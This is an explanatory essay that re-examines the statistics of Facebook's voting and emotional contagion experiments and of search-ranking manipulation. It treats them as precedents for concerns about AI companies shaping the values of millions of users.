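# Facebook's Voting and Emotion Experiments and the Search Engine Manipulation Effect as Precedents for Mass Value Shaping by AI

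## How a small effect on each person becomes a large total

Between 2010 and 2015, researchers ran and published three sets of experiments on how much one online service can change what people do, write or prefer. Facebook showed a message about voting to almost all of its adult American users on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. In January 2012, the company hid some emotional posts from several hundred thousand users and counted the emotional words those users then wrote. Epstein and Robertson built a mock search engine that put pages favouring one candidate at the top of its results.

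Writers on artificial intelligence now cite these experiments as precedents. A chatbot runs on a language model, an AI system trained to produce text, and one company can change that model for hundreds of millions of people at once. These writers worry about value shaping, a lasting change in what people care about or approve of, as distinct from a passing change in mood, opinion or behaviour.

The worry drawn from these experiments starts with the claim that an influence too weak to notice in any one person can still matter when one company applies it to millions. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, write that most ways of contacting voters do little to raise turnout, but that a service with enough users could change the behaviour of millions with a weak message. They note that George W. Bush won Florida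 in 2000 by only 537 votes. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, make the same argument about mood.

Search differs slightly because the reported effect on each person was large. Epstein and Robertson (2015), in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)*, claim that biased rankings can shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. Much of the alarm that followed was still about scale. According to Smithsonian Magazine, *Wired* journalist Adam Rogers thinks the danger lies less in scheming executives than in the number of people who rely on search engines.

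### Measuring an effect that nobody can see

People who saw a message about voting might vote more often than people who did not, even if the message had no effect, because people who follow the news may be more likely both to open Facebook on election day and to vote. Researchers deal with this problem by random assignment. For example, they might toss a coin for each of 2,000 townspeople to decide who receives a postcard about the election. Those who receive no postcard form the control group, and their turnout is roughly what the other group's would have been without the postcard. Because chance alone decided who was in each group, any gap in turnout comes from either the postcard or luck.

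Researchers usually state the gap in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. If turnout is 50% in the control group and 50.4% among people who got the postcard, the effect is 0.4 percentage points. It is also a relative increase of 0.8%, since 0.4 is 0.8% of 50, and confusing the two causes problems. When Bond and colleagues write that one group was "2.08% more likely" to click a button, they mean a gap of 2.08 percentage points, 20.04% against 17.96%. The relative increase was nearly 12%. Epstein and Robertson's main figure, in the paper that Epstein (2023) reproduced in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, is a relative increase. By their measure, a candidate who goes from 40 supporters in a group of 100 to 50 has gained 25%, which is a gain of 10 percentage points.

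The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that chance alone produces. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the standard error is 5 heads, so 45 or 55 heads would be unsurprising. A 95% confidence interval, as *On variation and uncertainty* defines it, extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate, so a measured effect of 5 points with a standard error of 2 has an interval from 1 to 9. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals they built this way would contain the true effect. When the interval excludes zero, researchers by convention call the result statistically significant, which means only that chance is a poor explanation for it; the effect may still be very small.

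Large companies can detect small effects because they can measure so many people. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation between individuals divided by the square root of the number of people. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* points out that this makes the standard error tiny in a large sample, even when individuals vary a lot. For a gap in turnout between two groups of n people each, where about half of everyone votes, the standard error is √(0.25/n + 0.25/n). With 1,000 people in each group, it is 2.2 percentage points, so an effect of 0.4 points can't be distinguished from chance. With 10,000 it is 0.7 points, which is still larger than the effect. With a million it is 0.07 points, and the effect is easy to detect. Bond and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers may have missed the effects of online messages because their samples were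 too small.

The standard deviation measures how much individuals differ. *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) distinguishes it from the standard error, which measures how precisely researchers know the average. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. If commutes in a city have a standard deviation of 20 minutes and a new bus lane cuts the average by 2 minutes, d is 0.1. A d of 0.2 is usually considered small.

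Kramer and colleagues report effects "as small as d = 0.001", which looks like a misprint for 0.01. They put the effect at 2.71 standard errors from zero in a comparison of about 310,000 people, which works out to a d of roughly 0.01. The same calculation reproduces their other three values. If users' scores followed a bell curve, a d of 0.01 would mean that a random user from the treated group had about a 50.3% chance of scoring higher than a random user from the control group, compared with 50.03% for a d of 0.001 and 50% for no effect. Both effects are very small, but the tenfold difference between them matters when the effect is multiplied by hundreds of millions of users.

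An intent-to-treat effect is the average effect on everyone assigned to a treatment, whether or not it reached them. If a charity mails a letter to 1,000 people, half of them open it, and the letter raises turnout by 2 percentage points among those who do, the intent-to-treat effect is 1 point. Bond and colleagues' estimates are intent-to-treat effects because some users had already voted by absentee ballot before the message appeared.

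Spillover is the effect of one person's treatment on the behaviour of that person's friends. For example, Ann gets the postcard and mentions it to Ben at dinner, and he votes because of it. Spillover can make an influence larger than it first appears, but it also makes it harder to measure. If Ben is in the control group, his vote narrows the gap between the groups, so a simple comparison understates the postcard's effect.

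### The sum and its margin of error

The basic sum is short:

total change = reach × average effect

Reach is the number of people exposed to the influence. If a message reaches 100 million people and raises their turnout by 0.4 percentage points, it adds 100,000,000 × 0.004, or 400,000, voters.

Voting is a yes-or-no act, so a rise in turnout of 0.4 percentage points means that, on balance, four people in every 1,000 voted who would otherwise have stayed at home. For those four, the influence decided whether they voted. The average can also hide movement in opposite directions. The message might have brought out six people in every 1,000 and irritated two others into staying at home. For something that varies by degree, such as how gloomy a person's writing is, the average doesn't show whether everybody shifted slightly or a few people shifted a lot.

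Multiplying a small effect by the number of people reached also multiplies its uncertainty. Suppose the 0.4 points came from an experiment with a standard error of 0.15 points, which would take roughly 220,000 people in each group. The 95% interval then runs from 0.1 to 0.7 points, so the total across 100 million people runs from 100,000 to 700,000 voters. A headline figure of 400,000 votes is only the middle of that range. At a billion people, the total runs from one million to seven million, and the upper end is still seven times the lower. If the interval ran from −0.1 to 0.9 points, the total for 100 million people would run from 100,000 votes lost to 900,000 gained, and nobody would know whether the message helped.

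Spillover between friends adds another multiplication. Bond and colleagues estimate the effect of one friend's message on a user, multiply it by the average number of friends, and multiply the result by the number of users. To use invented round numbers, suppose the effect is 0.02 percentage points per close friend and each of 100 million users has ten close friends. The total effect is then 0.2 points per person, or 200,000 people. But if the interval for the effect per friend runs from 0 to 0.04 points, the total runs from zero to 400,000, so it means little unless researchers measure the effect per friend very precisely.

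The effect and the reach must also refer to the same people. Suppose a letter goes to 100 million voters, half of them open it, and it raises turnout among those who open it by 0.8 percentage points. The letter adds 400,000 votes, which is 0.8% of the 50 million who opened it or 0.4% of the 100 million who were sent it. Multiplying the 0.8-point effect by all 100 million would wrongly give 800,000.

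### Five outcomes that are easy to confuse

Multiplying the average effect per person by the number of people gives a total for any outcome a researcher can average. A total of 400,000 could be votes, negative words or survey answers. The three original studies covered four quite different outcomes, and value shaping would be a fifth.

| Outcome | What a researcher might record | Who recorded it |
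|---|---|---|
| Action | A click, or a vote confirmed in public records | Bond and colleagues |
| Expressed mood | The share of positive or negative words in a person's posts | Kramer and colleagues |
| Stated opinion | A rating of how far someone trusts a candidate | Epstein and Robertson |
| Voting intention | An answer to the question of whom someone would vote for today | Epstein and Robertson |
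| Value | What someone cares about or approves of, before the influence and again long after it | Nobody in the three studies |

Each of these can change without the others changing. Someone who votes because of a message will probably choose the candidate she already preferred, so turnout rises without a change in opinion. Someone who writes more gloomily may feel worse, or may only be matching his friends' tone. Kramer and colleagues counted words with software whose results, they note, correlate with people's own reports of well-being, but they did not ask their users how they felt. They inferred from vocabulary that friends' emotions "influence our own moods."

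Epstein and Robertson's American experiments also measured voting intentions rather than votes, and participants couldn't act on those intentions because the election was an Australian one held years earlier. People can also change their minds about a candidate without changing their values. A reader who cares most about hospitals may switch to a candidate after finding ten pages in a row that praise the candidate's record on hospitals. The reader switches because hospitals still matter most to them, and the rankings have changed their beliefs about who would serve that value. Such a switch could still decide an election, and it would be a serious harm if the pages misled the reader.

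All four also differ from values in duration. Facebook showed its voting message on a single day and altered users' feeds for a week, while Epstein and Robertson's subjects spent an average of five to eleven minutes on the mock search engine. Epstein and Robertson concede that their effect may be transient, since attitude changes in a laboratory sometimes last only hours. They speculate that repeated exposure would make it stable, but they did not test this. To show value shaping, researchers would need to ask a treated group and a control group what they approve of, then repeat the same questions months later.

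### Company tests and the rules for research on people

An A/B test is a company's randomized comparison of two versions of a product on its own users. For example, a shop might show half its visitors a green button and half a blue one, then count the sales from each group. Kramer and colleagues present their experiment as one of the tests that Facebook continually ran on its News Feed, the ranked list of friends' posts and other items. A university researcher running a similar experiment would normally need informed consent, which means that people agree to take part after the researcher tells them that the work is research, explains its purpose, duration and foreseeable risks, and makes clear that they may refuse or stop without penalty. The researcher would also need approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that can approve a study, demand changes or reject it.

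In the United States, these duties come from the Common Rule, the federal rules protecting human research subjects. The current version, which the US Department of Health and Human Services published as *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), requires a review board to have at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other tie to the institution. The board may waive consent only if the risk is no greater than that of ordinary life, the study would be impracticable without the waiver, and the waiver does not harm the subjects' rights or welfare. The rules cover research that a federal department conducts, supports or regulates, and they define research as systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A company that pays for its own tests therefore falls outside them, however many people it tests.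 Verma, in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014), confirmed that the earlier version of the rules did not cover Facebook's emotion experiment. The adults who opened Facebook on 2 November 2010 had no consent form to sign, and National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook* says they all took part "unwittingly".

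## The 2010 Facebook voting message and its 2012 repeat

On 2 November 2010, Facebook randomly divided every American user aged 18 or over who opened the site into three groups. The largest group, of 60,055,176 people, saw a box at the top of their News Feed that encouraged them to vote. It had a link for finding a polling place, a button reading "I Voted", a count of the users who had clicked it, and small photographs of up to six friends who had clicked it. Bond and colleagues call this the social message. Another 611,044 people saw the same box without the photographs (the informational message), and a control group of 613,096 saw no box.

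98% of users got the social message and only 1% got nothing. This split suits a company that wants nearly everyone to see a new feature, but it makes the experiment imprecise. The standard error of a difference between two groups depends mostly on the smaller group, so the last 50 million people who saw the social message barely made the estimate more precise. If Facebook had shown the message to half of its users and nothing to the other half, the standard error for turnout would have been about 0.03 percentage points instead of 0.17.

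### Matching users to voting records

American states keep public records of who voted, but not of whom they voted for. *Yahtzee* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2013) describes how the researchers linked these records to Facebook accounts in 13 states. Their university's review board had approved matching people one by one, but Facebook asked for a method that would never link a particular user to a voting record.

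The researchers ran each registered voter's name and birth date through a scrambling function that sorted people into random groups of about five. Facebook ran the same function on its users, so anyone in both files landed in the same group. The researchers then told Facebook only how many people in each group had voted. One count reveals little about any single user, because it also covers about four other people. But the researchers repeated the process with dozens of different groupings. Across these, a voter's groups contained noticeably more voters than chance would produce, so the researchers could classify users as voters or abstainers with about 95% accuracy.

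This gave 6,338,882 matches, roughly a tenth of everyone in the experiment. In the 13 states, about one user in three matched. The rest were not registered, or had given Facebook a nickname or a different birth date. Younger users were harder to match, so the matched users don't represent all users. The 5% of wrong classifications matter less because they are equally common in all three groups. They shrink any difference in turnout between the groups by about a tenth, but can't create one.

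### Turnout in the three groups

Among matched users, turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher in the social message group than in the control group (P = 0.02). If the message had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in fifty. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.72 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from nearly zero to almost twice the estimate.

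The informational message had a measured effect of 0.00 points. Bond and colleagues conclude that friends' faces made the difference, and that simply telling people about an election may not work. The first conclusion has some support, because the social message also beat the informational one by 0.39 points, again with a standard error of 0.17. People who saw the faces were also 0.26 points more likely to click the polling-place link, an effect Facebook could measure very precisely because it logged everybody's clicks. The second conclusion has weaker support, because the standard error on the 0.00 is 0.28. The interval runs from about −0.55 to +0.55 points, so the informational message could have worked as well as the social one.

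In *Poked to Vote*, a commentary that *Nature* published alongside the study, Aral called it "some of the most convincing evidence to date" that online social signals can mobilize voters. By contrast, an earlier review of email experiments, which Bond and colleagues cite, had found online appeals to vote ineffective.

### From 0.39 points to 60,000 votes

Multiplying 60 million people by 0.39% gives about 234,000 extra voters. Bond and colleagues report only about 60,000 from the direct effect. The difference comes from whom they counted, and Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, spell out the method:

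6.3 million matched users ÷ 0.40 × 0.0039 ≈ 61,000 voters

The formula divides by 0.40 because the 13 states hold about 40% of the country's registered voters. This gives an estimate of how many users the researchers could have matched with records from every state, nearly 16 million. (The 2013 paper on matching puts the share of records at about a third, which would raise the total to 74,000.) The formula assumes that the message had no effect on the other 45 million or so users.

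That assumption is probably too cautious, though 234,000 is probably too high. Most unregistered users couldn't have voted whatever they saw on Facebook, so zero is about right for them. But the formula also leaves out registered voters whose names didn't match, such as someone who is Bill on Facebook and William on the electoral roll, and they could respond to the message like anyone else. Nobody knows how many of the unmatched users were registered.

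The standard error adds further uncertainty. Putting the ends of the interval for the 0.39-point estimate into the same formula gives roughly 9,000 to 114,000 voters. The figure of 60,000 is a reasonable central estimate from a cautious method, but the experiment can't narrow the range.

### The votes credited to friends

Bond and colleagues attribute most of the extra votes to people whose friends saw the message. They ranked friendships by how often the two people interacted on Facebook and counted the top fifth as close, which gave the average user about ten close friends. For each close friend who received the social message, a user was 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote. Other friends had no detectable effect on voting. The abstract also mentions friends of friends, but the main paper's result for them concerns clicks on the "I Voted" button.

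The effect through friends adds up to 1.8 percentage points per user, or 282,000 votes across the same roughly 16 million matchable users. The published total of 340,000 votes is the sum of the rounded figures, 60,000 direct and 280,000 through friends. About four-fifths of the total comes from the friend estimate, which is much harder to defend than the direct one.

Ordinary significance tests assume that one person's behaviour is independent of another's, but friends' behaviour isn't, so Bond and colleagues used a permutation test instead. They kept the friendship network and everyone's voting record fixed and had a computer reassign the messages at random many times. In the reshuffled data, any gap between friends of "treated" users and friends of "control" users was due to chance. Of these gaps, 95% fell between −0.181 and +0.174 points, and the real gap of 0.224 lay outside that range.

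Reshuffling the messages in this way assumes that a message had no effect on anyone, including the person who received it, but Bond and colleagues had just reported that it did. Athey, Eckles and Imbens (2015), in *Exact P-values for Network Interference*, show that the resulting p-values are "not generally valid" if the message also affects its recipient directly. In simple cases, a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time can give one 20% of the time. Bond and colleagues had run simulations that seemed to show their method was sound. To fix the problem, Athey and colleagues proposed choosing a set of users whose votes count in the test, leaving those users' own messages unchanged, and reshuffling only everyone else's.

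A second difficulty is that only one user in a hundred was in the control group. A person with ten close friends had about a one-in-ten chance of having any of them in it, so the experiment mostly compared people with ten treated friends to people with nine. The published total was calculated as if every close friend adds as much as the tenth, so it is wrong if one or two friends' faces are enough to remind someone to vote, or if a reminder works only when everyone seems to be voting.

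Bond and colleagues also say that they set the cut-off for a close friend "arbitrarily". It coincides with the top two tenths of friendships, the ones where the effect on voting rose above chance. Choosing a cut-off that matches where an effect appears tends to make the effect look stronger. They confirmed with a survey that people who interact most on Facebook are more likely to be close in real life, so it is sensible to identify close friends by how much they interact, though the exact cut-off is not well justified.

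Even without these problems, the spillover total would be imprecise. If the estimate of 280,000 varies about as much as the reshuffled estimates did, the true total could be anywhere from under 100,000 to nearly 500,000.

### The 2012 presidential election

Facebook repeated the experiment on 6 November 2012, and Jones and colleagues published the results in 2017. They expected a smaller effect because more people vote in presidential elections and campaigns already send many messages to people who might not vote.

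In 2010 everyone who saw the box could also see News Feed stories about friends who had voted, so nobody could tell which of the two mattered. In 2012 Facebook assigned them separately in a 2 × 2 design. The banner was the box at the top of the page, which named up to four friends. The feed stories appeared among the usual posts and reported that particular friends had voted. Of the users, 96% got both the banner and the feed stories, 2% got only the banner, 1% got only the feed stories, and 1% got neither.

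Jones, Bond and colleagues matched 15,060,897 users to voting records in the same 13 states. They analysed all of them, including the roughly one third who didn't open Facebook on election day, although the 2010 analysis had left such users out. They did this because Facebook had also sent election notifications to the phones of some users in the banner group, which drew people to the site who would otherwise have stayed away. As a result, the banner and control groups were no longer comparable among users who logged in. *Supporting Information for Social Influence and Political Mobilization* reports that the average age of these users was 37.8 in the banner group and 37.9 in the control group, a tiny difference but too large to be due to chance in a sample of that size.

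Turnout was 74.08% among those who got both treatments and 73.91% among the 150,139 who got neither. The interval for this 0.17-point difference runs from −0.05 to +0.40, so the simple comparison doesn't rule out that the message had no effect. Adjusting for whether each person had voted in 2010 raised the estimate to 0.24 points, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.44 (P = 0.027). Neither the banner alone (0.12 points) nor the feed stories alone (0.10 points) had an effect distinguishable from chance.

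Each close friend who got the banner raised a user's chance of voting by about 0.10 percentage points. Friends who got only the feed stories had no visible effect on others. This time the researchers used the corrected permutation test, which is stricter than the one used in 2010. The spillover result passed, since 99% of the reshuffled estimates fell between −0.09 and +0.07. The researchers also narrowed the definition of a close friend from the top fifth of friendships to the top tenth, which left an average of about five per person.

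| | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Users matched to voting records | 6.3 million | 15.1 million |
| Direct effect on turnout, in points (95% interval) | 0.39 (0.06 to 0.72) | 0.24 after adjustment (0.03 to 0.44) |
| Effect per treated close friend, in points | 0.224 | 0.10 |
| Average number of close friends | about 10 | about 5 |
| Published direct total | 60,000 votes | 90,000 votes |
| Range implied by the interval | 9,000 to 114,000 | 11,000 to 160,000 |
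| Published total through friends | 280,000 votes | 180,000 votes |
| Published overall total | 340,000 votes | 270,000 votes |

### How much the repeat adds

Adjusting for past voting is standard practice and usually a good idea, because people who voted last time are much more likely to vote this time, and the adjustment removes any imbalance that chance has left between the groups. Here it made the estimate only slightly more precise, narrowing the interval from 0.45 to 0.41 points. The result became significant mainly because the estimate rose from 0.17 to 0.24, which suggests that the small group with no message happened to contain slightly too many habitual voters. Correcting for that is legitimate, but it means the finding depends on a choice of analysis, and Jones and colleagues don't mention having fixed that choice in advance.

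The repeat was not independent either, because Jones, Bond and Fowler co-wrote both papers, and Facebook ran both experiments and held the user data. The results were also slow to appear. *A 120 Million Person Follow-Up to a 61 Million Person Experiment*, a 2015 AAAS conference abstract, announced them two years before the full paper.

In its favour, the second experiment took place in a different kind of election and used a better test for spillover, and the researchers posted their data publicly. They also reported that the wording of the banner's button made no difference to turnout. Half of the buttons read "I'm a voter" and half "I'm voting", because earlier research had suggested that the noun would bring out more voters.

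The direct effects in the two studies are more alike when both are measured among users who logged in. Jones and colleagues estimate that the 2012 effect of 0.24 points across all matched users amounts to about 0.35 points among those who logged in, close to the 0.39 points found in 2010. A rough weighted average of the two is 0.37 points, with an interval from about 0.15 to 0.59. The repeat therefore makes it fairly likely that a message of this kind raises turnout by a few tenths of a point. The spillover to friends is less certain, because the estimate per friend fell by more than half in the second study, even though that study defined close friends more narrowly, which should have raised it.

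A fully independent repeat would be hard to arrange because nobody outside Facebook can put a message on 60 million screens. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight months of paid social media advertising in five battleground states in 2020. The trial cost $8.9 million and covered 2 million voters, but campaign adverts differ from a notice that friends have voted. Other research gives some support to the finding that friends influence turnout. *A Digital Field Experiment Reveals Large Effects* studied Outvote, an app people used to text their own contacts and urge them to vote. The app skipped a random 5% of the contacts in longer queues, and the study found large effects on turnout among contacts who were sent a message. But sending a personal text takes far more effort than clicking a button, so the result can't confirm the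 size of Facebook's spillover.

### Digital gerrymandering

In a June 2014 New Republic article, *Facebook Could Decide an Election Without Anyone Ever Finding Out*, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain imagines that Mark Zuckerberg favours one candidate in a close race. Facebook can predict users' politics from the pages they like. In this scenario, Zuckerberg shows the voting message only to his candidate's likely supporters, and enough of them turn out to change the result without anyone lying or changing a voter's mind. Zittrain calls this digital gerrymandering, meaning that a service distributes information to serve its own ideological agenda instead of its users.

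Zittrain thought the usual safeguard, a backlash from angry users, would be weak here. The people with the most reason to complain are those who never get the message, and they may not know it exists. Every feed is different, so a suspicious user has no normal feed to compare with their own. Zittrain's numbers were slightly off (he gave the 340,000 votes as additional to the 60,000), but his argument requires only an effect above zero and a close enough election.

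In autumn 2014, a few months after the outcry over Facebook's emotion experiment, Micah Sifry reported in *Facebook Wants You to Vote Today* (Mother Jones, 2014) that Facebook had run undisclosed tests on election day 2012. The company had said it would help eligible users find their polling places and tell friends they had voted. Many users never saw the voting button, and some saw it only late in the afternoon. Facebook spokesman Michael Buckley told Sifry that some of those users were in a control group, some had logged in at the wrong time, and software bugs had excluded many others.

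Sifry also described a News Feed experiment in which the Facebook researcher Solomon Messing moved news stories shared by friends to the top of 1.9 million users' feeds in the three months before the 2012 election. In a survey afterwards, a little over 67% of occasional users said they had voted, against 64% without the change. Sifry called this a 3% boost to turnout, but the evidence is weak because voting was self-reported, and users who had spent weeks reading more news may have been keener to claim they had voted. After Sifry asked about the study, Facebook took down a video of a public talk that described it. The company said it wanted to protect the findings until Messing could publish them.

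Buckley defended Facebook by saying that it had always run the tests "in a neutral manner" and that who saw the button in 2012 was entirely random. The claim of randomness was true of the control group, but it is doubtful for people who missed the button because of a bug or because of when they logged in, since neither affects users at random. Someone who opens Facebook only after work may differ in age, job and politics from someone who has it open all day.

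The researchers could also point to outside review, since the University of California, San Diego's review board approved the 2012 design. Kiderra, in *Poked to Vote*, the university's own account, describes the message as nonpartisan. But a review board mainly asks whether a study could harm the people in it. A candidate who loses because her opponent's supporters saw more reminders is not a research subject, and neither are her voters. Taylor and Eckles (2017), in *Randomized experiments to detect and estimate social influence in networks*, point out that adding another million subjects to a digital experiment costs almost nothing, which can multiply any harm, and that effects that travel between friends can reach people the researchers never meant to include. Taylor worked at Facebook, and Eckles was an author of the 2012 repeat.

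### When a neutral reminder favours one side

A company can treat all of its users alike and still help one party, because its users are not a cross-section of voters. Sifry cites Pew Research Center surveys showing that women were 10 points more likely than men to use Facebook, and that young people were almost twice as likely to use it as those over 65. Women and young people both leaned Democratic, so he concludes that a button that treated all users alike probably brought out more supporters of Barack Obama than of Mitt Romney.

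Invented figures can illustrate how large such an effect could be. If a reminder sent to everyone brought out 340,000 extra voters, 55% of them Democrats and 45% Republicans, the Democrats would gain 187,000 votes and the Republicans 153,000, a net Democratic advantage of 34,000 across the country. If Facebook instead sent the reminder only to the half of its users it classified as Democrats, and 90% of those classifications were correct, it would bring out 153,000 Democrats and 17,000 Republicans. The net advantage would then be 136,000, four times as large, even though the reminder went to half as many people.

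The partisan effect of a neutral message depends on the politics of the few people in every thousand whom it moves to vote, not just on the tilt among all users. Neither experiment recorded how anyone voted. If most of those people were older users who had just joined the site, the message could even have helped the Republicans. Other ways of raising turnout also favour one party or another. A drive to register students helps the party that students prefer, and few people would call it rigging. With Facebook, though, one company decides who gets the reminder, and outsiders can't check what it decided.

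Outsiders could not see the effect in the election results either. The 340,000 additional votes in 2010 were 0.14% of the voting-age population. Midterm turnout rose by 0.9 points from 2002 to 2006 and by another 0.6 points by 2010, so a change as small as Facebook's would not stand out from ordinary variation. Bond and colleagues could detect it only because they knew who had received which message.

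In 2014 Facebook promised that almost every adult American user would see the button that year and that it would do no research with it. Sifry remarked that the public had only the company's word for this. The worry returned when Common Dreams (2016) discussed whether Facebook might act against Donald Trump. The article found no evidence of such a plan but described the company's ability to carry one out as a serious concern in itself.

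Zittrain opposed a law against digital gerrymandering, because in the United States a company has a constitutional right to choose what it presents. He preferred an idea he credits to Jack Balkin of Yale Law School, under which online companies would become "information fiduciaries" with duties to their users like those of a doctor or lawyer. They would promise not to personalize content for ideological ends, keep automatic records of how they used personal data, and let users see what their feed would look like without personalization. In return, the government might offer tax breaks or legal immunities. Zittrain told WBUR (2014) that he would rather act while it was too early to tell than wait until nothing could be done.

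## The 2014 emotional contagion study

Users could see Facebook's voting message, but they had no way of noticing the experiment the company ran in January 2012, which left posts out of their feeds. Kramer and colleagues wanted to know whether emotional contagion, the transfer of feelings from one person to another, happens online. Laboratory experiments had already shown that moods pass between people who meet, but someone who spends an hour with a cheerful partner may feel better just because the hour was pleasant. Studies of friendship networks had found that friends have similar moods, but this could also happen because similar people befriend each other or because the same event affected them both. A rival theory was that other people's good news makes readers unhappy with their own lives.

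The paper is best known for the dispute over consent, which led Verma to publish the journal's expression of concern. Its measurements also have problems.

### How Facebook altered the feeds

The study ran from 11 to 18 January 2012 and covered 689,003 people who used Facebook in English. It consisted of two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. Facebook hid some of the positive posts by users' friends in one experiment and some of the negative posts in the other. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted at least once during the week.

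A program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) sorted the posts, so the researchers never read them. LIWC contains lists of words that its developers associate with particular emotions. A post counted as positive if it contained at least one word from the positive list and negative if it contained at least one from the negative list, so some posts were both. By this rule 46.8% of posts were positive and 22.4% were negative.

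Whenever someone in the positive experiment loaded the News Feed, Facebook left out each positive post with a probability of 10% to 90%, depending on the user's account number. A post left out once could appear when the user loaded the feed again, and it stayed on the friend's own page. Facebook did not alter direct messages.

Hiding posts changes a feed even if the posts have no emotional content, so the study used control groups to account for this. Because 46.8% of posts were positive, a user with a 50% chance of losing each positive post lost about 23.4% of the feed. A matching control user lost the same share at random. In the negative experiment, the same 50% chance removed only 11.2% of the feed, so that experiment needed a separate control group.

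Kramer and colleagues then calculated the percentages of positive and negative words in what each person wrote that week. They compared each treated group with its control group, giving more weight to people who had lost more posts. The groups' use of emotional words had not differed significantly in the week before the experiment.

### One word in a thousand

When Facebook hid positive posts, the share of positive words in users' own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04. When it hid negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. All four changes were consistent with emotional contagion.

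The largest effect was a change of one word in a thousand. Pew Research Center's *Facebook’s experiment causes a lot of fuss for little result* (2014) quotes a Facebook post in which Kramer gave the same figure. The 689,003 users wrote about 122 million words during the week, an average of 177 each (197 among those who posted something). At that rate, the change was one positive word fewer for every five or six people that week.

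This conversion is rough. Kramer and colleagues averaged percentages across people, so someone who wrote four words counted as much as someone who wrote a thousand. The 0.1 is also rounded. *Despite emotions, Facebook is not contagious* (2014), a post on a researcher's blog, describes the paper's chart as showing a fall from around 5.25% positive words to just over 5.1%. That is a relative fall of 2% or 3%.

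Users also wrote less. Those who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words than their control group, and those who saw fewer negative posts wrote 0.3% fewer. For the average user, a fall of 3.3% is about six words a week, some thirty times the change in positive words. Kramer and colleagues call this a withdrawal effect, and it bears directly on whether emotional posts are more engaging, which they say Facebook was testing. The statistics are puzzling, though. The 0.3% fall is 7.2 standard errors from zero and the 3.3% fall is only 4.8, but with groups of similar size the larger fall should be more standard errors from zero. The paper doesn't explain this, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

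### The misprinted effect size

The paper's other numbers confirm that its smallest printed effect, the d of 0.001, is very probably a misprint for 0.01. For two groups of equal size, d is approximately

d ≈ 2t / √n

where t is the number of standard errors between the estimate and zero, and n is the number of people in both groups together. For the rise in negative words, t is 2.71 and n is about 310,000, which gives 5.42 ÷ 557, or 0.0097.

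| Posts hidden | Words counted | Change in points | t | d, printed | d, recalculated | P, printed | P, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | −0.1 | −5.63 | 0.02 | 0.020 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Positive | Negative | +0.04 | 2.71 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Negative | Negative | −0.07 | −5.51 | 0.02 | 0.020 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Negative | Positive | +0.06 | 2.19 | 0.008 | 0.008 | < 0.003 | 0.03 |

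The recalculated values are approximate because the formula assumes a simple comparison of two groups, whereas Kramer and colleagues used a weighted regression. But the weighting seems unlikely to have shifted only one of the four values by a factor of ten.

One P value also looks wrong. The paper prints "P < 0.003" for the rise in positive words, but a t of 2.19 corresponds to a P of about 0.03. Chance alone would therefore produce a gap that large about one time in 35, not less than one time in 300. This makes the rise in positive words the weakest of the four results, with a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.11 points.

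Nobody seems to have noticed these errors. The journal's July 2014 correction dealt only with Guillory's university affiliation, and The Atlantic's *Everything we know about Facebook's secret mood manipulation experiment* quoted the d of 0.001 without comment.

The misprint matters because the paper's closing argument depends on it. Kramer and colleagues write that "an effect size of d = 0.001 at Facebook's scale is not negligible" and that in early 2013 an effect of that size would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. They don't show how they got this total, and it can't come from d alone, because d is expressed in standard deviations and doesn't measure how many words people write.

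The total can be estimated from the paper's other numbers. Each user in the experiment wrote about 25 words a day. At that rate, a hundred million people would write 2.5 billion words a day, and 0.04% of that is a million negative words. Facebook had many more users than that, so the published total looks too low, possibly because it was calculated from the wrong d. The corrected total strengthens the argument from scale, but it still assumes that Facebook hides posts from everyone, and it is still a count of words.

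### Do emotional words show how people feel?

Kramer and colleagues say their result matters for public health because emotions affect physical well-being. Their argument holds only if the words people post reflect what they feel.

Word lists ignore context, so "I'm not happy" would count as positive. Panger (2017), in *Emotion in Social Media*, gives two examples from a project that uses a different list to track happiness on Twitter. The day the television series *Lost* ended registered as a low point, perhaps because "lost" is a negative word. So did the killing of Osama bin Laden, although many Americans were celebrating. Short posts make the problem worse. HIIG's *All the world's a laboratory* notes, crediting John Grohol, that LIWC's developers first tested it on diaries and other long personal texts.

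Panger tested LIWC. For a week he repeatedly asked 344 Facebook users and 352 Twitter users how they felt, and he had them rate the emotions in their own recent posts. The median Facebook post had eight words, one of which was on an emotion list. LIWC's scores had a correlation of 0.19 with users' own ratings of their Facebook posts, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Combining each person's posts raised this to 0.27. But LIWC's correlation with how people had felt day to day was 0.09, too weak to distinguish from zero.

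Other researchers got similar results. Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019), in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window...*, used four studies in which young adults reported their feelings throughout the day. These reports neither predicted the emotional words in their Facebook posts nor followed from them, but ratings by human judges who read the same posts consistently predicted how people felt. The British Psychological Society describes a study of recorded everyday speech that compared 1,579 LIWC scores with people's reported moods and also found no association.

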